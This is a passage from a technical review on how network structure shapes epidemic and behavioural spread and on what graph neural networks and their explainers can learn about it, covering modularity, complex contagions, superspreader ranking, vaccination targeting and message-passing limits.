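
The effect of moderate community structure is less clear. Sah, Leu and colleagues (2017), in *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure*, used social networks from 43 animal species to build a theoretical model, and found that modularity had little effect on disease risk over most of its range. Outbreaks became smaller and longer only above a certain level of modularity, because networks with many cohesive subgroups trapped infections in a few of them and delayed spread to the others. They suggest that a model based only on group size and local variation in contacts may be enough for less divided populations. Sah et al. (2018) describe a similar pattern for clustering, which has little effect at moderate levels but makes outbreaks smaller and longer at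 extreme ones.

Salathé and Jones, by contrast, reported qualitatively the same results at lower values of Q. The two-group calculation is closer to Sah and colleagues' findings, since a disease that crosses easily between groups is delayed only slightly. Both teams agree that strong divisions matter.

### When one contact is not enough

In all these models, a single infected neighbour can pass on the disease, and each further infected neighbour adds an independent chance of infection. But people often take up a new habit or technology only after several of their contacts have done so. Centola and Macy called such processes complex contagions in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). Clustering can help these contagions spread.

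Suppose people adopt a behaviour as soon as two of their neighbours have, and it starts with two people who are neighbours. In the network where everyone has degree 4 and there are no short cycles, nobody else has two adopting neighbours, so the behaviour never spreads. In the network of separate triangles, it spreads to the third person in the starting pair's triangle and then stops. If everyone is instead arranged in a ring and connected to the two nearest people on either side, the degree is still 4 but the triangles overlap. The next person along is a neighbour of both adopters and adopts too, then the next does, until everyone has adopted.

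An ordinary disease spreads least easily on the ring. To get past any given point, it has to cross at least one of three edges, and all three fail with probability (1 − T)³. If T is below 1, this is bound to happen somewhere in each direction on a long enough ring, so a large epidemic is impossible. A few random shortcuts across the ring would help the disease spread considerably, because it needs only one edge to reach a new area. They would help the behaviour spread much less, since a single shortcut gives the person at its far end only one adopting neighbour. Centola and Macy's title refers to this weakness of shortcuts.

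Even the effect of degree can reverse between epidemics and cascades. In Watts's *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), a node becomes active once a certain share of its neighbours is active. If the share is 20%, one active neighbour is enough for a node with four, but a hub with 22 neighbours needs five. On a network without short cycles, a cascade from a single node can take off only if following an edge leads to more than one onward edge on average, counting onward edges only from nodes that one neighbour can activate. This average is 3 when every node has degree 4, 1.7 with Poisson degrees, and 0.45 in the network where 10% of the nodes are hubs with degree 22. The cascade therefore dies out only in the network with hubs, even though that network has the lowest epidemic threshold of the three.

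Community structure can both help and hinder a complex contagion. Suppose there are two equal groups in which everyone has a great many contacts, a share m of them in the other group. People adopt a behaviour once 30% of their contacts have, and half of the first group starts with it. The rest of the first group see it among 0.5(1 − m) of their contacts, which reaches 30% only if m is at most 0.4. Once the whole first group has adopted, people in the second group see the behaviour among a share m of their contacts, so they adopt only if m is at least 0.3.

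The behaviour therefore reaches everyone if m is between 0.3 and 0.4. With stronger grouping it stays in the first group, and with weaker grouping people have too few early adopters among their contacts to be persuaded. Nematzadeh and colleagues reported a similar optimum in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (2014). For an ordinary disease in two equally dense groups, m does not affect the epidemic threshold.

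The contrast seems to be weaker on real networks. In *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread*, Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of contagion on 580 animal networks from 65 species. Animals in the model became much more likely to adopt a behaviour once about half of their contacts had it. The team adjusted the behaviour to spread as fast as the disease on random networks of the same size and density, then measured how long each took to reach 75% of the animals on the real network.

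Higher modularity slowed the disease and sped up the behaviour in networks with many communities, but made no difference to either in networks with few. The type of contagion and the measured features of the networks together explained only about 14% of the variation in spreading times, and differences between species accounted for much of the rest. Half of the networks had no more than 31 animals, and 221 of them came from a single species of ant, though leaving that species out did not change the direction of the results. Infected animals never recovered in these simulations, so the findings are about the speed of spread, not the final size of an outbreak.

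Finding the structural cause of a cascade therefore requires knowing the spreading rule, which isn't always obvious. Wijayatilake and colleagues point out that infection may resemble a complex contagion if the risk does not rise in proportion to the dose. In the five-person network from the beginning, if H and A both start with a disease for which T = 0.4, B, a neighbour of both, has a 64% chance of catching it. Removing the edge between A and B would reduce this to 40%. If H and A instead start with a behaviour that requires two adopting neighbours, B is certain to adopt it, but never can if that edge is removed. An explainer that gave the edge a moderate score could be correct about the disease, but it would badly understate the edge's role in spreading the behaviour.

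## Which nodes are superspreaders, and are they also the nodes most at risk?

A superspreader is a node that causes far more infections than the average node, either directly or through the chain it starts. Some people are superspreaders because they are unusually infectious, for example because they shed more virus or stay ill for longer. Others are no more infectious than anyone else, but their position in the network means the disease can travel far from them. A map of contacts shows people's positions but not how infectious they are.

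### Differences in infectiousness

If everyone were equally infectious and met others at random, the number of people each case infects would follow a Poisson distribution. Epidemiologists usually let the expected number of infections each person causes vary according to a gamma distribution, so the actual number follows a negative binomial distribution, with mean R₀ early in an outbreak and variance R₀ + R₀²/d. The dispersion parameter d, usually written k, is small when a few people cause most of the infections. Lloyd-Smith and co-authors introduced this measure in 2005, after the SARS epidemic.

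A case infects nobody with probability (1 + R₀/d)^(−d). With R₀ = 2.5, that probability is 72% when d is 0.1, compared with 8% under a Poisson distribution.

For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put the dispersion parameter at about 0.1, so roughly 10% of cases may have caused 80% of infections. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives estimates of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS. Estimates for COVID-19 vary widely. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reviewed 28 studies whose mean estimates ranged from 0.04 to 2.97, though 93% reported values below 1.

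These figures measure how uneven transmission is but don't explain why. Position in the network alone can make it very uneven. In the earlier example, where 10% of nodes are hubs with 22 edges and the rest have two, hubs cause about 96% of infections early in an outbreak once the first case has passed the disease on, even though everyone is equally infectious. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA* inferred a wide variation in infectiousness from case counts, but could not determine whether biology or social behaviour caused it. Superspreaders are also hard to identify in advance. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that those in the SARS epidemic shared no obvious identifying attributes.

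### Choosing one starting point

Degree is the simplest measure of position, but it counts only a node's own edges. The k-core method also accounts for how well connected a node's neighbours are. It first removes all nodes with one edge, and repeats this until no such nodes remain. The removed nodes form shell 1. It then removes nodes with two edges or fewer in the same way to form shell 2, and so on towards the core.

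*Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues, 2010) compared the two measures in SIR simulations on several real networks. One network covered 8,622 inpatients in Swedish hospitals and linked those who had stayed in the same quarters. Two of the patients each had 96 contacts, but one was in shell 63 and the other in shell 26. Outbreaks that started with the patient in shell 63 often spread widely, while those that started with the other mostly stayed nearby. A third patient, also in shell 63 but with far fewer contacts, spread the disease about as well as the first patient in that shell.

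They also tested betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node. For each measure, they compared the size of outbreaks starting from its top-ranked patients with the size of those starting from the same number of the best spreaders. The shortfall was over 40% for betweenness. Over most of the range they tested, the shortfall for the k-core ranking was about half that for degree, although the two did about equally well for the top 2% of patients. When they rewired the network at random while keeping every patient's degree, all the hubs moved into the core and spread the disease equally well. The k-core's advantage therefore comes from structure that degree does not capture.

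However, the k-core ranking is coarse. In the five-person network, C and D are in shell 1, and H, A and B are in shell 2. With T = 0.4, an outbreak from H infects about 1.8 other people on average and one from A about 1.4, but the k-core ranking ranks them equally.

Non-backtracking centrality gives a finer ranking, and there is a good theoretical reason to use it near the epidemic threshold. Let w(j→i) be the probability that an infection that has just reached j from i goes on to cause an epidemic. On a network with few short cycles, and just above the threshold, these probabilities are small and approximately satisfy

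w(j→i) = T Σₘ w(m→j),

where m runs over all of j's neighbours except i. This is the eigenvector equation of the non-backtracking matrix. Node i's chance of starting an epidemic is then approximately T times the sum of w(j→i) over its neighbours j, and that sum is its non-backtracking centrality. Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Leveraging percolation theory to single out influential spreaders in networks*, proved that this measure is optimal at the threshold on networks that locally look like trees. In simulations it also worked well away from the threshold and on real networks, except those embedded in physical space. But as with the threshold estimates, the eigenvector can be concentrated on a small part of the network, a problem that *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) notes for some networks.

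### Choosing several seeds, or people to vaccinate

The best single spreaders do not necessarily make the best group. In the hospital network, outbreaks that started from several of the highest-degree patients infected more people than outbreaks that started from several patients in the innermost shells. Patients in the innermost shells tend to be each other's contacts, so their outbreaks overlap. When Kitsak and colleagues chose starting patients who were not neighbours, outbreaks grew larger under both rankings and reached about the same size.

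Vaccination requires yet another choice, because its purpose is to break paths between other people. Suppose two groups of 500 people, each with a mean degree of 4, are connected only through X, who has one contact in each group. At T = 0.5, an epidemic infects about 400 people in a group. Ignoring outbreaks that die out early, we can compare X with other people:

| First case | Average number infected |
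|---|---|
| X | 320 |
| Random member of a group | 371 |
| Member with 10 contacts | 461 |

Vaccinating X reduces the average outbreak that starts with a random group member by 51 cases, from 371 to 320, even though X is a poor place to start an outbreak. Vaccinating the person with 10 contacts prevents only two or three cases.

Optimal percolation generalises this idea. The task is to find the smallest set of nodes whose removal destroys the giant component. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed an approximate solution. They score each node i by its Collective Influence,

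CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) Σⱼ (kⱼ − 1),

where kᵢ is its degree and j runs over the nodes at a chosen distance from i. Their algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats until the giant component is gone. At distance 1, a node with six neighbours that are all hubs of degree 22 scores 5 × 6 × 21 = 630. A hub with 22 neighbours of degree 2 scores only 21 × 22 × 1 = 462.

On a network of Twitter users, the algorithm removed enough nodes to destroy the giant component. Removing the same number by degree, k-core or other simple rankings left 30% to 70% of the network connected, and those rankings needed about 50% more nodes to destroy the giant component. Many hubs were connected to each other, so removing all of them was partly redundant.

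Morone and Makse called the nodes they found "influencers" and presented their method as a solution for both spreading and immunization. Many later papers assumed that the same nodes served both purposes, although the equivalence is exact only for a threshold model with particular thresholds. Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, tested the assumption on 51 real networks, using an SIR-like model in which each infected node has one chance to infect each neighbour. They chose seeds by repeatedly adding the node that most increased the average outbreak size, which guarantees at least 63% of the largest possible average.

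The best nodes to remove were rarely the best seeds. As seeds, they often did worse than the same number of nodes chosen at random, and choosing seeds by degree generally worked better. A likely reason is that an outbreak reaches well-connected nodes anyway, so seeds in remote parts of the network add more new cases. The best seeds also depended on the disease. They were similar at half the threshold and at the threshold itself but very different at twice the threshold, so no ranking based only on the network can be right for all three.

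Holme (2017), in *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, found this disagreement even in exact SIR calculations for connected networks of three to seven nodes. In one seven-node network, the best nodes for starting an outbreak, vaccinating, and detecting an outbreak early are all different when the transmission rate is between about 1.62 and 1.78 times the recovery rate. At low transmission rates, the three choices usually coincide and high degree matters most. At higher rates, the best node to vaccinate is more often one whose removal breaks up the network.

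The evidence suggests a different starting point for each purpose:

| Purpose | Ranking to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One seed near the threshold | Non-backtracking centrality | May focus on a small dense group |
| One seed when some hubs are peripheral | k-core | Many nodes tie |
| Several seeds | Degree, with seeds kept apart | Best set changes with T |
| Several people to vaccinate | Collective Influence, or betweenness if communities are strong | Chosen nodes may be poor seeds |

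Researchers have not agreed on a single way to rank nodes since then. In *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) survey methods from simple centralities to reinforcement learning, and treat choosing seeds and removing nodes as separate problems. They report that nodes with high k-core values are not always the most influential, and that finding a method that works across different networks is still an open challenge.

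### When risk and influence are equal

A node's risk is its chance of becoming infected, and its influence is how far an outbreak spreads if it starts there. On an undirected network where everyone is infectious for the same length of time, the average size of an outbreak that starts at node i equals the number of nodes multiplied by i's chance of infection when the first case is chosen at random. This holds because we can model an outbreak by marking each edge with probability T, the chance that it transmits infection, and a marked path from i to j also leads from j to i.

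In the five-person network with T = 0.4, an outbreak from H infects 2.8 people on average, including H. If the first case is chosen at random, H therefore has a 2.8/5, or 56%, chance of being infected. C has a 39% chance, because an outbreak from C infects just under two people on average. In a large network above the threshold, a node's chance of being caught in an epidemic therefore equals its chance of starting one. In simulations by Kitsak and colleagues, where infected nodes recovered after one attempt to infect each neighbour, the best spreaders were, as expected, also infected most often, and they tended to be infected earliest.

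This equality does not apply to the number of people a node infects directly. Suppose each edge independently connects a node to the large outbreak with probability 0.3. A node of degree k is then infected with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

| Degree | Risk of infection | Onward edges once infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 19 |

Increasing a node's edges from 10 to 20 adds less than three percentage points to its risk of infection, but more than doubles the number of neighbours it could then infect. A model trained only to predict who gets infected therefore gains little accuracy by distinguishing a node with 10 edges from one with 20, though the second may cause many more infections.

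### How the equality breaks

Kenah and Robins point out that infectious periods vary in every known infectious disease. A longer infectious period increases a person's influence but not their risk. The effect can be large, as the table below shows for a large random network with Poisson degrees, a mean degree of 4 and an average transmissibility of 0.5.

| Infectious period | Chance that a random first case starts an epidemic | Share infected in an epidemic |
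|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Constant recovery rate | 64% | 80% |
| Half infect nobody, half infect every susceptible contact | 40% | 80% |

In the last case, half the population has no influence but the same risk as everyone else. With a constant recovery rate, two people who each have four contacts have the same 87% risk of infection in an epidemic. But if one is infectious only long enough to have a 10% chance of infecting each contact, and the other long enough to have a 90% chance, the first has a 23% chance of starting an epidemic and the second has a 97% chance.

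Miller's *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* proves a more general result for large random networks. For a given average transmissibility, variation in infectiousness makes an epidemic less likely without changing its size, as long as infectiousness is unrelated to susceptibility and degree. Variation in susceptibility reduces the size of an epidemic but not its probability. Miller's simulations on a network of 100,000 nodes matched these results. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) suggests that the variation in infectiousness seen in SARS is consistent with a low probability of an epidemic.

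Contacts can also be one-sided. Allard, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread*, give the example of handling and delivering goods, and note that a simple mask is thought to protect other people more than its wearer. They draw an arrow from one person to another if the first would infect the second. A person's incoming arrows measure their risk, and their outgoing arrows measure how many people they can infect directly.

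A person's contribution to an outbreak's growth is proportional to the number of their incoming arrows multiplied by the number of their outgoing arrows, so the relation between the two affects the whole outbreak. Suppose half the population has two incoming and six outgoing arrows, while the other half has six incoming and two outgoing. Each new case then infects three others on average. If half the population instead has two of each and the other half six of each, the average rises to five, although the total number of arrows is the same. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* similarly distinguishes superspreaders with many contacts, who also tend to catch the disease early, from those who are biologically more infectious, who do not necessarily catch it early.

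In the population where people at higher risk tend to spread less, tracing a case back to its source leads to someone with five outgoing arrows on average, while tracing forward to a person the case infected leads to someone with three. Allard and colleagues therefore recommend tracing in both directions to find superspreading events and prevent further infections.

An explanation of why a node was infected is like backward tracing. If A infects H in the five-person network, a correct explanation of H's infection identifies A and the edge between them. It doesn't need to include C or D, whom only H can infect. To find out whom H would infect, we have to look at what happens to the other nodes, for example by rerunning the outbreak with H as the first case.

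## What can a graph neural network learn about structure from node states?

What a GNN needs to know about a network depends on what it has to predict. Suppose it receives everyone's current state and has to predict who will be infected tomorrow. If each infected neighbour independently passes on the disease with probability β per day, a susceptible person with n infected neighbours becomes infected with probability

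1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

The number of infected neighbours is the only feature of the network that affects a person's risk of infection. Someone with three infected neighbours runs the same risk whether they have 3 contacts or 50, whether or not those contacts know each other, and whether or not one of them is a hub. Recovery at a constant rate does not depend on the network. If everyone is ill for a fixed time instead, the GNN also needs the time at which each person fell ill. The network's structure helped to determine who is infected today, but today's states already reflect that.

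A GNN can therefore make the best possible one-step predictions without learning anything about clustering, communities or hubs. A faithful explanation of such a model should credit only a person's own state and their infected neighbours. It would also be correct about that day's infection, but it could not show which people are superspreaders.

### Tasks that require structure

Structure starts to matter when the prediction covers several steps. Suppose A is infected in the five-person network and everyone else is susceptible. C has no infected neighbours, so C's risk for the next day is zero. But if T = 0.4, C has a 20% chance of catching the disease before the outbreak ends. Removing the edge between A and B lowers this to 16%, because the disease can no longer reach H through B. A one-step prediction cannot show that this edge, which doesn't involve C, accounts for a fifth of C's risk.

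Structure also matters when some infections are hidden. If A and C are both ill and H is untested, H is probably infected or recovered, since every path between A and C runs through H. The two cases provide much less information about D.

| Task | What a perfect predictor needs |
|---|---|
| Next step, all states known | Own state and number of infected neighbours |
| Final outcome, seeds known | All the paths from the seeds, including how they overlap |
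| Current state, some infections hidden | The position of each node relative to the known cases |

### Counting infected neighbours

Some common GNN designs cannot learn even the one-step rule. If a GNN averages its neighbours' messages, a person with 2 infected neighbours out of 4 looks the same as a person with 4 out of 8, although at β = 0.3 their risks are 0.51 and 0.76. Taking the maximum is worse, because one infected neighbour then looks the same as five, for which the risks are 0.30 and 0.83. A sum preserves the number of infected neighbours, k, from which the GNN can compute the risk as 1 − (1 − β)^k.

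The graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most widely used designs, has a different problem. It counts each node as its own neighbour and divides every message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts. For a susceptible person with four contacts, an infected contact of degree 2 contributes 0.26 and an infected contact of degree 22 contributes 0.09. The disease is equally likely to cross either edge, so the GCN has to learn to undo this difference.

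Dehmamy, Barabási and Yu (2019), in *Understanding the Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks in Learning Graph Topology*, showed that averaging can completely hide degree. They gave every node the same input, the number 1, and trained one-layer GNNs to output each node's degree in networks of 20 nodes. The version that summed neighbours' values learned this perfectly from as few as 50 examples. The version that averaged them failed however many examples it had, because an average of ones is always one. Adding degree to the inputs solves this problem, but then the modeller has supplied that structural information.

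Summing once gives a node's degree, and summing p times can give the number of walks of length p that start at it. Dehmamy and colleagues proved that a GNN with fewer than p rounds cannot learn this number in general, and that p or more rounds are enough if the output of every round also goes directly to the final layer. Some measures that identify influential nodes can be calculated from these counts. For example, the Collective Influence of a node at distance 1 is (d − 1)(w − d), where d is its degree and w is the number of two-step walks from it. Two rounds of summing supply both d and w. However, training a GNN to predict the next day's infections does not reward it for calculating them.

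Dehmamy and colleagues also tested whether GNNs can recognise how a network was built. The Barabási–Albert (BA) model grows a network by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces hubs. The GNNs had to distinguish small BA networks from networks with randomly placed edges. A GNN that used only sums reached 53.5% accuracy, little better than guessing, while one that combined sums, averages and GCN-style messages reached 98.8%. Distinguishing BA networks from rewired copies in which every node kept its degree was much harder, but the best accuracy was still 90%. A GNN can therefore detect some structure beyond degree, at least when it is trained on labels that describe structure, which are a much more direct signal than node states.

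### Triangles and identical neighbourhoods

In two separate triangles and in a ring of six nodes, every node has two neighbours. If all nodes also have the same input, they receive the same messages in every round, so training cannot make their outputs differ. But an outbreak from one node can reach at most three nodes in the triangles and all six in the ring. At T = 0.9, it infects an average of 3.0 nodes in the triangles and 5.7 in the ring, including the seed.

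*Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) explains that this limit comes from the Weisfeiler–Leman test, an old procedure for comparing graphs. The test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours. Standard message passing cannot distinguish two graphs that the test fails to distinguish. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that adding layers does not help, because the limit applies at any depth.

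Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that standard message passing cannot, in general, count triangles. The same applies to any other connected pattern of three or more nodes if the count excludes cases with extra edges between those nodes. Message passing can count stars, which consist of a central node and some of its neighbours, if the count includes those cases. A connected triple is a star with two arms, so message passing can compute the denominator of the clustering coefficient but not the numerator.

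Chen and colleagues measured the mean squared error as a share of the variance, so a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. The table compares GIN, a GNN in which each node sums its neighbours' messages, with the GCN and with their own design, which processes each node's neighbourhood as a small graph. The figures are for the best of five training runs.

| Design | Triangles, random graphs | Triangles, equal degrees | Three-armed stars, random graphs |
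|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.68 | 1.82 | 0.44 |
| GIN | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.0002 |
| Chen and colleagues' design | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

GIN appears to count triangles quite well in ordinary random graphs, but much less well in graphs where all nodes have the same degree. This is probably because graphs with more edges or higher-degree nodes tend to have more triangles, so GIN can estimate the number without detecting any. A GNN trained on epidemics could use the same shortcut, and its predictions might then correlate strongly with clustering across the training networks even though it responds only to degree.

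### A known seed removes some of the ambiguity

These are worst-case results, and Chen and colleagues note that the Weisfeiler–Leman test separates almost all pairs of graphs. Epidemics also differ from most of these examples because the nodes do not all have the same input. Suppose one node in the two triangles is infected, and one in the ring. After one round, the infected node's two neighbours have received a signal. In the triangle, these neighbours are connected to each other, so in the second round each receives a message from a node that already has the signal. This doesn't happen in the ring, so two rounds are enough to distinguish the two graphs. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) likewise lists a specially marked node among the conditions that allow message passing to count more than it otherwise could.

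So with enough rounds, a GNN can compute each node's distance from a single seed and how many of the node's neighbours are at the same distance. In the network where everyone belongs to two triangles, transmission to those same-distance neighbours is often wasted. The GNN can therefore, in principle, detect the kind of clustering that slows an outbreak from a known seed.

A seed does not always let a GNN distinguish two structures. If we add a seventh node, connect it to all six others and make it the seed, the GNN again cannot distinguish the triangles from the ring. At T = 0.5, each of the other nodes has a 75% chance of infection if they form triangles and a 78% chance if they form a ring, so the GNN would lose little accuracy by ignoring the difference.

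Several newer designs go beyond the Weisfeiler–Leman limit. Gonon and colleagues proved that message passing can approximate practically any function on graphs of a fixed size if each node also receives random numbers as inputs, which distinguish otherwise identical nodes. They caution that such inputs may make a GNN generalise worse, and suggest averaging its predictions over several random draws. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses randomness to reveal cycles more directly. A simple version gives each node +1 or −1 at random, sums the values of each node's neighbours for three rounds, and multiplies each node's result by its starting value. Averaged over many draws, the contributions from other nodes cancel, leaving the number of three-step walks that return to the node, which is twice its number of triangles.

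Other designs run a GNN on each node's neighbourhood separately, but *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) reports that these cannot count the cycles of more than four nodes that pass through a given node. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) describes a simpler remedy of adding structural information to each node's initial inputs. The modeller then supplies this information, so good predictions do not show that the GNN learned to detect it.

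It isn't clear that predicting epidemics requires any of this. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* notes that many node-classification tasks are limited instead by the data or by problems with depth. For one-step contagion, a sum over a node's neighbors is enough.

### How far information travels

If the only seed is more than two steps from a node, a GNN with two rounds of message passing can't distinguish a distance of three steps from one of ten. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the task is to classify each node by whether it is more than five steps from a particular node. A GNN with only a few rounds can't classify every node correctly, even though most nodes belong to the same class as their neighbours.

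Adding rounds can cause over-smoothing, in which the representations of different nodes become increasingly alike. In long-horizon prediction, this could erase the difference between a hub and its neighbours. But Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica show that over-smoothing is not inevitable. On a standard citation network, representations in some designs became more alike with depth, while in GIN the differences between neighbours grew enormously. They also argue that over-smoothing alone does not explain why deep GNNs predict poorly, since training problems and overfitting can also cause poor predictions. Prediction depends on whether nodes with different labels remain distinguishable.

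A related problem is over-squashing, in which a GNN loses information from distant nodes when it compresses messages from a rapidly growing number of nodes into a fixed-size representation. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) measures it by how much a small change in one node's input changes another node's final representation. The effect shrinks with distance and is especially weak when only a few paths connect two regions of the graph.

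Strong community structure creates this situation. Suppose a single path of three edges leads from an infected person into another community, and everyone on it has ten contacts. In a GNN that averages over contacts, each step multiplies the signal by a tenth, so a thousandth of it arrives. At T = 0.5, the disease gets through with probability 0.125. Training can amplify the signal somewhat, but it is mixed with signals from everyone nearby. The GNN may therefore miss the people who connect communities, although they could be the best people to vaccinate. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica object to treating over-squashing and such bottlenecks as the same thing, so poor predictions across communities do not by themselves establish the cause.

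### What trained GNNs have learned about contagion

In 2021, Murphy, Laurence and Allard ran what are still among the clearest tests of whether a GNN learns a spreading rule. They simulated four processes: an SIS disease, a complex contagion, two interacting diseases, and an epidemic among regions linked by travel. For the first three, they used networks of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4, and trained the GNN on 10,000 time steps. Some networks had edges placed at random and others came from the BA model. The GNN received the network and every node's state, and predicted each node's next state. It had a single round of message passing, so it could only use information from immediate neighbours.

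For the SIS disease, the true probability that a node with n infected neighbours became infected was 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ, with β = 0.04. In the complex contagion, the chance of adoption rose with the number of adopting neighbours, peaked at about 23 and then fell, as if people lost interest in something too popular. The GNN learned both rules well, even though its training data contained only outcomes, not probabilities. It was also more accurate than tabulating how often nodes with n infected neighbours became infected, because the data included very few cases where n was large.

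GNNs trained on BA networks generalised better across degrees than those trained on random networks, though they were not always more accurate for nodes with few neighbours. BA networks have hubs, so they cover a much wider range of degrees. In a random network of this size and mean degree, hardly any node has more than about a dozen neighbours, so the data would not cover the falling part of the complex contagion.

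Murphy and colleagues then tested the GNN trained on BA networks on data unlike its training data. They used its predictions to run whole simulations on random networks of 2,000 nodes with different mean degrees. The simulations reproduced the point at which an outbreak begins to persist or spread widely. For the disease and the complex contagion, they matched the true process essentially perfectly.

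This is strong evidence that the GNN learned the local rule, but not that it learned how structure sets the threshold, because the simulation applied the rule repeatedly to each node of the new network, whose structure then determined the threshold. An explainer applied to one of the GNN's predictions could find only the local rule. To find out how a hub affects the whole outbreak, we would have to run the learned simulation with and without the hub.

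Versions of the graph neural network that summed the messages from a node's neighbours learned the infection rule. So did versions that used attention, which gives each neighbour's message its own weight, without forcing the weights to add up to 1. Versions that averaged the messages or took their maximum did not learn the rule, and neither did the GCN or the standard graph attention network, whose weights do add up to 1. Murphy and colleagues think these versions failed because their methods make it hard to distinguish nodes of different degrees. Stacking two GCN layers helped a little but did not solve the problem.

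Even the successful GNN's attention weights were hard to interpret. They were correctly close to zero for infected nodes, whose recovery doesn't depend on their neighbours. But for susceptible nodes, the weights could be high for healthy neighbours, which have no effect on infection. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the contributions of these neighbours cancel out later in the calculation. Anyone who read the weights as an explanation would therefore mistake healthy neighbours for sources of infection, even though the model's predictions were right.

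Accurate predictions also do not show that a real network was needed to make them. Murphy and colleagues trained a GNN on daily COVID-19 cases in 52 Spanish provinces and territories, using 2018 travel data to link them. A version that treated every province as independent performed about as well. They suggest that lockdowns and distancing had made events within each province more important than travel between them. Any travel routes an explainer picked out in the full model would therefore have been unnecessary for good forecasts.

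### Predicting outbreaks near the threshold

*Predicting the critical behavior of complex dynamic systems* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looked further ahead and predicted how many people would eventually be infected. It combined an attention GNN, which learns the SIR rule, with a recurrent network that tracks the outbreak over time. The tests used random networks, BA networks and a real social network (Hamsterster). On the BA and Hamsterster networks, the size predictions remained accurate close to the threshold, where outbreaks under identical conditions can end very differently. Predictions of the full distribution of outbreak sizes were more accurate further from the threshold.

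The evidence that the GNN learned the rule is weaker than in Murphy and colleagues' study. Its errors in estimating transition probabilities were about seven to eight times smaller than those of two simple baselines, but the training targets included the true probabilities, which real epidemic data would never provide. The part that estimated the rule also received each node's representation from both before and after the transition. The attention weights add up to 1, so a single round of attention cannot distinguish 2 infected neighbours out of 4 from 4 out of 8.

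Wang and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see how much each contributed. The table shows how accurately each version classified nodes by whether they ended up recovered.

| Version | Random | BA | Hamsterster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network only | 68.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| GNN only | 85.2% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Full model | 87.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% |

The GNN clearly helped on random networks. On the other two, the recurrent network was nearly as accurate without it. This is not surprising for BA networks, because the training data used transmission probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, all above the threshold of about 0.05. At most of these values, an epidemic infects the great majority of nodes, wherever they are in the network.

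### Finding hidden infections

Detecting asymptomatic cases is a more demanding test of structure, because the observed states alone do not show which apparently healthy people are infected. In *Identifying Asymptomatic Nodes in Network Epidemics using Graph Neural Networks* (Pinto, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), a simulated disease without recovery spread from one person until it had infected 20% of a network. The GNN received a single snapshot in which some infected people appeared healthy, and had to identify them. It was a two-layer GCN whose inputs included degree, betweenness, and the share of known cases one, two and three steps away. It also used observed betweenness, which counts only the shortest paths between known cases. This measure alone was the baseline.

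On small-world networks, which have high clustering and a few random shortcuts, the GNN beat the baseline at every level of detection. When half the infections in a network of 3,000 people were visible, asymptomatic cases made up 93% of the GNN's top-ranked 1% of people, compared with 85% for observed betweenness. The GNN did equally well on networks four times as large as those in its training data.

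On BA networks of 3,000 people, the GNN beat the baseline only when 90% of infections were hidden. Pinto and colleagues suspect that hubs exchange messages with so many nodes that all the nodes' representations become too similar. The way the GCN combines messages may also contribute, since it gives a node's own inputs little weight if the node has many neighbours. For a hub with 199 neighbours, its own observed betweenness has a weight of 0.005, compared with 0.03 for that of a neighbour with four contacts. This could explain why the GNN did worse than a measure that was among its inputs.

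The GNN also did better on the type of network it was trained on than on the other type, so at least part of what it learned was specific to that type. But Pinto and colleagues did not test it without the centrality inputs, so it may have learned how hidden infections relate to the network, or mostly how to combine centrality measures that already contained this information.

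## How do saliency, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer assign credit for an infection?

Suppose a susceptible person has four infected contacts, each of whom passes on the disease within a day with probability 0.5. Let xⱼ be 1 if contact j is infected and 0 if not. The person's risk is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.5x₁)(1 − 0.5x₂)(1 − 0.5x₃)(1 − 0.5x₄),

which is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 when all four are infected. Suppose also that a GNN has learned exactly this formula. The model and the process then agree, so any disagreement between explainers comes from the explainers themselves. They disagree a great deal, even though the four contacts are interchangeable:

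| Method | Score of each contact | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.0625 | How fast the risk changes with this contact's state |
| Integrated gradients | 0.234 | This contact's share of the rise in risk from zero |
| GNNExplainer | 1 for two contacts, 0 for the other two | Whether the contact is in a small set that is enough for the prediction |
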